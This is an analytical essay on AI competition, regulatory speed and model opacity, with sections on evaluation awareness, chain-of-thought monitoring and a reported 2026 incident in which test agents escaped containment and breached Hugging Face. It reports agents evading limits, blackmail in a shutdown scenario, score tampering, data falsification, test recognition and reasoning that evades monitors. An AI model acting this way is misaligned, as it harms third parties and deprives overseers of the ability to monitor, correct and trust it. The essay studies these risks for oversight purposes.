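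Grace, Young and Hart also mention the objection that their argument would justify alarm about many technologies that turned out to be manageable. Computer chips, for example, improved exponentially for decades. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so a regulator with a 24-month cycle would have faced about one doubling per cycle. The argument is much stronger for a technology that doubles several times in that period, so its strength depends on the measured rate of doubling.

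Governments can't rely on forecasts to know when they need to be ready, since small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is less than 50% likely in 2027, but argues that a plan should work whether or not it arrives then. This is sensible, but people who prepare early may write rules before they understand the technology and regulate the wrong thing, as the Commission's first draft might have done if negotiations had finished sooner.

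### Which parts of oversight can AI speed up?

The more hopeful reply is that AI can also help people decide faster, and some of the work clearly can go faster. METR's thousand or so test runs for a model should take about a day, and much of the remaining week or two is spent repairing broken software and checking for cheating. AI already helps flag suspicious runs, but it has been much less useful for designing new tests.

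AI can speed up drafting too, but drafting is only part of making a rule. Suppose research and drafting take 8 months of the regulator's 24, and consultation, votes and preparation take the other 16. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole cycle still takes nearly 17 months. With the capability doubling every four months, it grows about 18-fold in that time instead of 64-fold, which is better but still leaves the regulator far behind. Companies and lobbyists can also use AI to submit thousands of pages of objections, which the regulator has to consider.

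Votes and consultations are slow partly because people have to persuade one another and accept the result. Some governments can call early elections, but voters still need time to hear the arguments. Countries that sign a treaty need to believe that the others will keep it, and a record of keeping promises takes years to build. Learning from harm is also slow, because the harm has to happen first and someone has to trace its cause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Grace, Young and Hart quote, worries that if very capable systems follow soon after the first serious warnings, there will be little time for them to influence research and decisions.

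Governments can move quickly once they are alarmed. The British government introduced its emergency coronavirus bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. But by then people were already dying, and most legislators agreed that they had to act. An AI risk that experts dispute until a late stage would not produce the same agreement.

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. A government could similarly decide beforehand which test results would require a developer to stop. The slow political debate would then happen before an emergency, and only the testing would have to be fast, although this works only if the tests can detect the danger.

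Monitoring is the task that is hardest to do without AI help. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. Nobody can read everything so many agents do, so people will have to leave much of the checking to other AI models, and they can trust the results only as far as they understand those models.

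## What do developers not understand about the systems they train?

People can leave AI models to check one another only if they know how those models behave. AI developers know much less about their models' behavior than most engineers know about their own products, mainly because of how training works.

### How training differs from programming

When a bank's software charges a customer the wrong fee, an engineer can find the line someone wrote to calculate the fee, read it and correct it. AI developers write code too, but the code that runs a finished model does little more than multiply and add using the model's weights. That code would look much the same for a model that translates Finnish as for one that plays chess, because the skill is in the weights, which nobody wrote.

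During training, a program measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers as a single number, the error. For each weight, it works out whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the error, and then adjusts the weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how much the error changes per unit change in the weight. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.0001, the program lowers the weight by 0.0002. It adjusts billions of weights this way at once, and repeats this many thousands of times.

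No one decides what a particular weight is for. The training procedure keeps whatever reduces the error, so one weight may end up helping with grammar, long division and the plot of *Hamlet*. Developers can print out every weight, but a person reading one per second would need more than 3,000 years to read 100 billion of them, and would probably understand the system no better afterward.

Training also leaves open anything that the error doesn't measure. Suppose a program has to find a rule that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 3 into 6. Doubling works, but so does doubling the number x and then adding (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added part is zero in all three examples. For the number 4, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 14. Trained networks usually end up with something closer to the simple rule, or they would be useless outside their training data. But a developer can't tell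 from a perfect score on the examples which rule the network has learned.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Developers may not know how a model works inside, what it can do, or how it will behave in untested situations. Each of these gaps caused surprises in 2026.

Anthropic had been selling Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about nine months when it announced that the model used a small set of internal patterns for multi-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), this structure emerged during training without anyone designing or programming it. The company had built and sold the model without knowing about one of its more important parts.

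OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra before it could say whether the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. In August, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach this level, Business Standard reported. OpenAI later concluded that it had.

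In the July incidents, OpenAI failed to predict how its agents would behave. During tests of how well they could hack, the agents used unauthorised channels to communicate, reached the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure the agents' skill, and it found out what they would do with a route into another company's systems only when they used one.

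### Evidence for a decision to stop

People can stop something without understanding it, but they seldom agree to do so without evidence. A company that halts a training run accepts a definite loss to avoid a harm that might not happen, and its investors will want to know why. Suspicion is sometimes enough. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules, on the grounds that the model "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. But by then the company also had the Hugging Face break-in as evidence.

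A law or treaty needs a limit that both sides can measure. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is fairly easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's danger, and a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. If the legal limit were 1.5, the company could claim to be well within it while an inspector claimed it was going nearly twice as fast as allowed.

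A worried developer must also persuade its rivals, because one unworried company was enough to start the race in the earlier two-developer example. According to Business Standard, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks. He changed his mind when newer systems gave him much more evidence of what they could do and how they failed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had warned in July that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them.

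Much of this evidence came from break-ins that had already happened, and it didn't convince everyone. The Cyprus Mail reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed suggestions of a pause, which would also reduce the company's chip sales. A developer that could show a dangerous tendency inside a model before it caused harm would have a much better chance of persuading people like Huang.

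### What a clean test result is worth

Tests can miss rare behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

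At a rate of 2 in 500, a test of 100 runs would include no attacks about two-thirds of the time, but a million similar tasks would produce about 4,000. A short run of good behaviour therefore proves little about a system that people use millions of times a day. Few real tasks resemble these exercises, so the figures don't show how often Astra carries out attacks when customers use it.

Testers can also choose the wrong situations. OpenAI planted two tempting but forbidden targets near some very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its report that passing such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

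More runs and more varied situations would help with these problems, but less so if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2024, while Anthropic was testing Claude 3 Opus, the model remarked that someone might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to see if it was paying attention. Such remarks have since become common. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can recognise a test when someone asks them directly. They proceeded as follows:

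1. They collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, such as people's chats and coding sessions.
2. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each one was a test. The wording mattered, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, according to which worked best on a sample.
3. They gave each transcript a score equal to the share of questions on which the model answered "test".
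4. They calculated how often a model would score a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Google's score rose from 0.76 to 0.87, for example, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

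Comparisons between developers are less reliable, because all the models tended to classify transcripts written by Claude as real use. In one experiment, the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The trend within each company does fit other work. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability to tell tests from real use grew steadily with size.

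Li and colleagues measured how well models can spot a test when asked. A model that can do so may not consider the question without being asked, or act on the answer if it does. The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does sometimes change a model's behaviour. Anthropic uses a scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and also plans to shut Claude down. Some earlier models threatened blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but before it had written anything, its internal activity contained patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed those patterns and reran the scenario, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour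 may have depended partly on recognising the test.

Outside testers have begun to discount their own results because models can recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised tests so often and the time for testing was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

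A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is, because it might not attack a real system the way it attacks one it believes is fake. Astra often considered that the British exercises might be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. But dismissing the attacks for this reason would be rash, because in some real incidents other companies' models wrongly described their surroundings as simulated and then did things outside their instructions.

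One possible remedy is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, after which it behaved in tests as it did in use. They had trained that model to treat tests differently, so they knew how it behaved in use. A developer testing a new model doesn't have that knowledge to check the results against.

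### Reading a model's internal activity

Experiments like these depend on interpretability, research that tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues reported the discovery inside Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. A model processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers wanted to translate that list into words.

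For each layer, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the internal state would affect the model's later output, and averaged the result over 1,000 varied texts. Averaging removes effects specific to any one text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a given word. The result is a table of numbers, J, called a Jacobian. Multiplying J by the layer's internal state, h, approximates what that state would contribute at the last layer, where the model's ordinary output step can turn it into a ranked list of words.

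The words often name things that appear nowhere in the text. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears on the list before the model answers "8". To test whether the "spider" pattern affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", and the model answered "6". In a pre-release audit, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, faked a better performance score by editing the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared on the list as it typed the false numbers.

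This is real progress. Neel Nanda, who leads similar work at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. But the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic also doesn't know what determines which concepts enter this set of patterns.

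An auditor who finds "manipulation" on the method's list has a reason to look more closely, but a list with nothing suspicious on it doesn't show that the model is safe. The auditor also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that keeps its weights secret can't expect rivals to check the result themselves.

### Reading what a model writes

Developers rely more on a simpler method, which is to monitor a model's chain of thought. Many models write out this text as they work through a problem before answering, and another model can read it for signs of misconduct. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. It is most useful when an action could have an innocent explanation. If a model does badly on a safety test, for example, its answers alone may not show whether it could not do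 better or was holding back.

However, a model need not write down everything that influences it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. In each one they found internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary use, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of having noticed a test. Even for the same prompt, the internal signal and the written text were only weakly correlated, always below 0.19. Their internal measure was fairly crude, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, a response that gives no sign of noticing a test doesn't prove that the model hasn't recognised it.

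Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) cites research showing that a model trained to make its reasoning look better may keep misbehaving and hide its intent. In mid-2025, a group that included Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's coverage of Astra's release.

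OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote there. When OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules about the style or content of their reasoning, GPT-5.5 managed it in only 1.7% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra succeeded in 60.9%.

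OpenAI could not yet explain why reading its models' written reasoning, one of its main ways of monitoring them, had become less reliable with Astra, and it was still investigating. Astra tends to write less reasoning and can do more without writing any. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task Astra can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not caused the change by directly rewarding or punishing what the reasoning contained.

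The Cyprus Mail wrote that OpenAI had admitted it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems, but the company's statement did not go that far. The findings about evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told its model, Astra, to avoid detection. In one of these tests, a specialised monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and in its tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

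The last of these claims partly depends on the weakened method. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI judged these cases by reading the models' chains of thought, so a model whose reasoning revealed less could be flagged less often without behaving any better. The size of the improvement is hard to know, but it is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests based on actions. In one, it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

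OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised to explain its approach in the coming months. Regulators and rivals can hold OpenAI to that limit only if it publishes the figure.

### Drugs, markets and animals

People safely use many things that they don't fully understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane only worked out its main mechanism in 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Investors buy shares without being able to predict the stock market, and farmers worked with horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works. These people relied on testing, limits and experience, and AI developers could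 perhaps do the same.

This objection is strong, and it is right about ignorance of internal workings. A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if they know what it does, at what dose and to whom. Looking inside an AI model matters mainly because it might reveal what the model can or will do. If tests and experience could settle that, developers would need interpretability much less. But AI has only part of the advantages that drugs, markets and animals had.

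Developers replace their models every few months, and what they learn about one may not hold for the next. By contrast, aspirin has had the same active ingredient since 1899, so each year of use adds to what doctors know about it. OpenAI found that its monitoring worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Joe Benton, a researcher who recently left Anthropic, told the Cyprus Mail that if companies carry on like this, "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them".

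Repeated trials are easier with AI than with drugs. A large drug trial may involve a few thousand different patients, while a developer can quickly run exact copies of a model through tens of thousands of tasks. However, knowing about a test can affect its results. Patients often feel better when they think they are getting a new medicine, so drug researchers give some of them a placebo without telling anyone who got which. AI testers don't yet have an equally dependable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

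The harm was also mostly limited. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before its maker withdrew it there in 1961. New cases ended once women stopped taking the drug. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges introduced automatic halts, and trading now stops for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, except near the end of the day. The halt works even if nobody understands the fall, because everyone can see the index.

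Most mistakes by AI models are small, and a developer can usually withdraw a faulty model unless others have copied its weights. But a flaw affects every running copy at once. The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test. Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months, without adequate safeguards, AI could direct swarms of agents able to take control of large parts of the internet. His forecast is contested, but harm on that scale would be much harder to undo than a bad prescription. AI development also has no single visible number, like a share index, that everyone could use to decide when to halt.

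Drug regulation also shows how a regulator can act without proof of danger. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide. Nobody yet knew that it caused birth defects, but American law required the manufacturer to provide evidence that its drug was safe, and she found the evidence inadequate. A rule like this holds back a product until its safety is better understood, whereas AI developers can generally carry on until someone shows that a model is dangerous.

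To apply such a rule to AI, regulators would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence of safety. If they asked for proof that a model would behave well in every situation, no developer could provide it and the rule would amount to a ban. If they accepted clean test results, the most capable models might pass partly because they detected that they were being tested.

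## How do competition, speed and opacity strengthen one another?

Collecting evidence that a model is safe takes time, and a developer in a close race has little of it. Competition therefore adds to opacity, which in turn makes the competition harder to end. Several such links connect the three arguments, but others work in the opposite direction, because frightening events can make companies and governments more careful.

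| What changes | What follows | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Competition gets closer | Developers test for less time and know less about their models | Reinforces it |
| The danger is uncertain | Developers disagree about it and can't agree to slow down | Reinforces it |
| Progress speeds up | A lead of a few months is worth more | Reinforces it |
| AI does more of the research | Progress speeds up and fewer people understand the results | Reinforces it |
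| AI causes a visible incident | Developers pause some of their work | Dampens it |
| The public becomes alarmed | Haste brings investigations and new laws | Dampens it |
| Outside evaluators gain access | Other people can check what developers claim | Dampens it |

### Less testing, less agreement

Suppose a new model has 16 serious flaws, and each month of testing finds half of those that remain. After four months, one flaw is left. If a rival's launch leads the developer to stop testing after two months, four flaws reach its customers instead of one.

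Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but companies' own evidence can be weak too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Competition could plausibly lead a company to release a model on such a weak case, though a company without rivals could also run a poor survey.

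Uncertainty about the danger then makes an agreement to slow down less likely. In the payoff example, one unworried developer was enough to make a worried one race. When the evidence is weaker, developers' estimates of the danger will differ more, so at least one developer is more likely to be unworried. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of concluding that the danger is small, the chance that at least one will is 67%. Evidence good enough to cut each developer's chance to 5% would reduce the chance for the group to 23%.

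The split among technology executives over Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown fits this pattern. They disagree partly because their interests differ, so better evidence wouldn't remove all of the disagreement. Uncertainty can also lead to caution, as when OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do. But a single company can act on a suspicion more easily than a group of rivals.

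### What a lead is worth

If AI capability doubles once a year, a developer with a three-month lead has a model about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead gives it a model twice as capable as its rival's. Faster progress therefore gives developers more reason to cut corners to gain a small lead.

This holds only if rivals don't also catch up faster. If they needed about three weeks instead of three months, the leader's advantage would fall back to 19%. So a developer in a fast-moving industry has a strong reason to keep its methods secret.

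### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages assessing Anthropic's research. Under their arrangement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR said that the public must now rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

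Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

Both of his reasons depend on Anthropic having rivals. Without them, it would have nobody to accelerate and no commercial secret to protect. Because of competition, then, the public didn't learn something that Anthropic and METR both knew. This is secrecy rather than opacity, since somebody has the information, but a legislator deciding whether AI research needs a speed limit is hardly better off than if nobody had it.

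McCandlish's argument about risk is serious. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, two companies' progress was self-amplifying only because each gained from the other's improvements. If secrecy halved those gains, their combined reproduction number would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 and the amplification would stop. The same secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the industry's reproduction number was above or below 1.

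But this argument doesn't cover everything that Anthropic held back. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August Risk Report expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that doubt would have taught rivals little about how to go faster. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't tell from a redacted report whether the missing passages would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the company.

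Full publication would not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. METR's interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items from METR.

Governments could weaken this link without forcing companies to publish their methods. Drug regulators routinely read trade secrets without passing them on to competitors, and an AI regulator could read METR's full report on the same terms. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

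### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

Handing research to AI speeds it up, but staff lose some of the understanding they would have gained by doing the work. An engineer who approved an AI-written program after a quick look may not know why it contains an odd exception, as someone who wrote it usually would. That engineer will find it easier to ask an AI model to make the next change too, so over time fewer people would be able to take the work back.

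Investigators of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had this problem, because they needed one of the models involved to help them work out what had happened. The breach began in tests of the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

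*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) both describe warnings that OpenAI had well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and exchanged messages on an improvised board | A team at OpenAI noticed both |
| 27 June | Used the message board to move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
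| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI responded to an alert about its own systems, and concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking their limits in May, although apparently nobody understood how far this would go. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is therefore only partly right to describe the agents as hacking for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Staff investigated an alert and then decided not to act on it. OpenAI understates this when it says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

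Blaming competition for that decision would be a guess. Stopping one test would probably have done OpenAI little harm, and the staff on call may simply have misjudged the danger. The evidence for opacity is better. OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, so it had been teaching a behaviour it didn't want. One agent received a reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate.

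People outside OpenAI knew much less. The company didn't have to let anyone investigate, and reporting such incidents was voluntary in the United States. European reporting rules may not have covered the internal model that did most of the work, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI did invite two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI limited their work to the week of the attack, so the most detailed independent account doesn't cover the weeks when the company had its warnings.

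METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Three people working 40 hours a week and reading one message or file a minute would have needed nearly ten weeks to get through them, even without looking at the agents' reasoning. The investigation therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material.

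Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators hadn't noticed the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught any lies. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. With more time, people could have checked more of the work themselves. But if the number of agents keeps growing faster than the number of investigators, the same amount of extra time will help less in each new investigation.

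### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of accidents that no single mistake explains. He began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more.

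In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow classified systems by their complexity and coupling. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents normal because they result from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

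The Hugging Face breach was complex. A tool for storing software became a message board, and the agents later obtained login details for the system meant to monitor them. The breach fits the description of tight coupling less well. The agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, but OpenAI's staff had first seen them reach the internet more than six weeks earlier and could have stopped the test on any day in between. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. So this was largely a failure to act on warnings, which a better-run company could have avoided.

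Perrow's theory also leaves out that AI agents, unlike faulty valves, can look for a way past the next safety device. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. That calculation no longer holds if hundreds of agents are testing the barriers and telling one another what works.

AI development as a whole is complex but still fairly loosely coupled. A developer can pause a training run for weeks and resume it later, whereas a nuclear reactor needs cooling even after its operators shut it down. AI development would become more tightly coupled if AI did most of the research and nobody had time to review each step.

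Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but rarely have serious accidents. But their staff practise the same operations for years, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

Perrow's most useful argument for AI developers is that one organisation can hardly handle both complexity and tight coupling well. Complexity requires decisions by people close to the work, who can respond to surprises, while tight coupling requires central rules that everyone follows at once. OpenAI now plans to centralise its response to incidents, which should help when agents act within hours. But a team close to the work made the first sighting in May, and a central office can act on such a sighting only if the team reports it and somebody takes it seriously.

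### How incidents can slow the race

The breach also gave AI companies more reason not to rush. OpenAI paused some of its work, and in August the Alabama attorney general's office sent it a subpoena, according to Sabin. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

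A company has more to lose from an accident if it expects subpoenas and new laws to follow. In the payoff example, this moves the company towards the case in which developers that trust each other stay careful. Public alarm can therefore change what a company wants to do even before a legislature passes a law.

Outside evaluators gained access over the same year. For a report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the breach, METR asked for more access, including the ability to run the models involved and study their training data. In September, Sam Altman accepted Amodei's proposal to give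 independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Business Standard.

All this access still required the companies' consent. The response to incidents also started late, because the warnings in May and June had little effect and only the break-in at another company had a large one. An incident can slow the race only if people notice it and can recover from it.

Some disclosures may both slow the race and intensify it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed gives legislators a reason to act. It could also convince a rival that the payoff is close and that this is the worst time to slow down.

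### Weighing the links against each other

The race accelerates itself only if the links that reinforce it outweigh those that dampen it. Suppose a rival's launch puts extra pressure on developers. They test less, so the danger becomes less certain, which makes an agreement harder to reach and creates new pressure equal to 0.6 of the original. The next round adds 0.36, the one after that about 0.22, and the total settles at 2.5 times the original pressure.

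If each round instead produced 1.1 times as much new pressure as the last, the total would grow without limit. If public alarm and outside checks reduced that figure to 0.8, the total would level off at five times the original pressure. So the reinforcing links can make a race much worse even when they don't make it grow without limit.

Nobody has measured the real figure. Researchers would need to know, for example, how many days of testing a developer drops when a rival announces a launch, and how many developers change their minds about slowing down when new evidence appears. They have only a handful of companies and serious incidents to compare. Measurement is also harder because companies feel competition every day, while public alarm rises after an incident and may fade before a legislature votes.

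The links between competition, speed and opacity also make it harder to estimate the probability of the whole argument. Suppose someone thinks the premises about each are 50% likely to be true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. But if the premise about speed is 70% likely given strong competition, and the premise about opacity is 80% likely given both, the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%.

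The premises also share some evidence. METR's work supports claims about both speed and opacity, so a serious error in its methods would weaken both premises. The dampening links can also make one premise less likely when another is true. For example, if opacity leads to a public disaster that persuades rivals to accept a common limit, competition may stop driving the race. If this effect is strong, the chance that all three premises stay true for long could be lower than 12.5%.

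## Have people held back other technologies despite competition?

Rivals have accepted shared limits on several dangerous technologies, sometimes after a disaster and sometimes before one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace used this history to argue against the belief that people will inevitably build any profitable technology. Two years later, she helped write AI Impacts' argument from speed.

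### Grace's argument against inevitability

Grace starts with machines that nobody builds because they are useless. She argues that advanced AI belongs in this group if it would probably kill the people who built it, and that understanding the danger would be enough to stop them from building it.

Most developers expect to survive and profit, so her examples of valuable technologies matter more. She lists about ten that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other inventions simply waited for someone to make an effort. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939. (AI has no such shortage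 of effort, so the penicillin example is less useful here.)

Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless. Mechanize similarly dismisses the halt to human cloning and the near end of nuclear power in the United States as mere delays. But a ten-year delay could be very valuable if safety research made progress during it.

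Opacity need not prevent a slowdown either, in Grace's view, because obstructing a technology takes much less understanding than making it work well.

Grace even doubts that a developer should race when its rival does. In one of her models, the rival puts all its effort into speed. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving humanity stuck with a mediocre future. The other developer still does best by working only on safety and giving up any chance of finishing first, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. She admits her models are crude, and this result depends on the rival using the other developer's safety research.

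### Who would have kept the gains?

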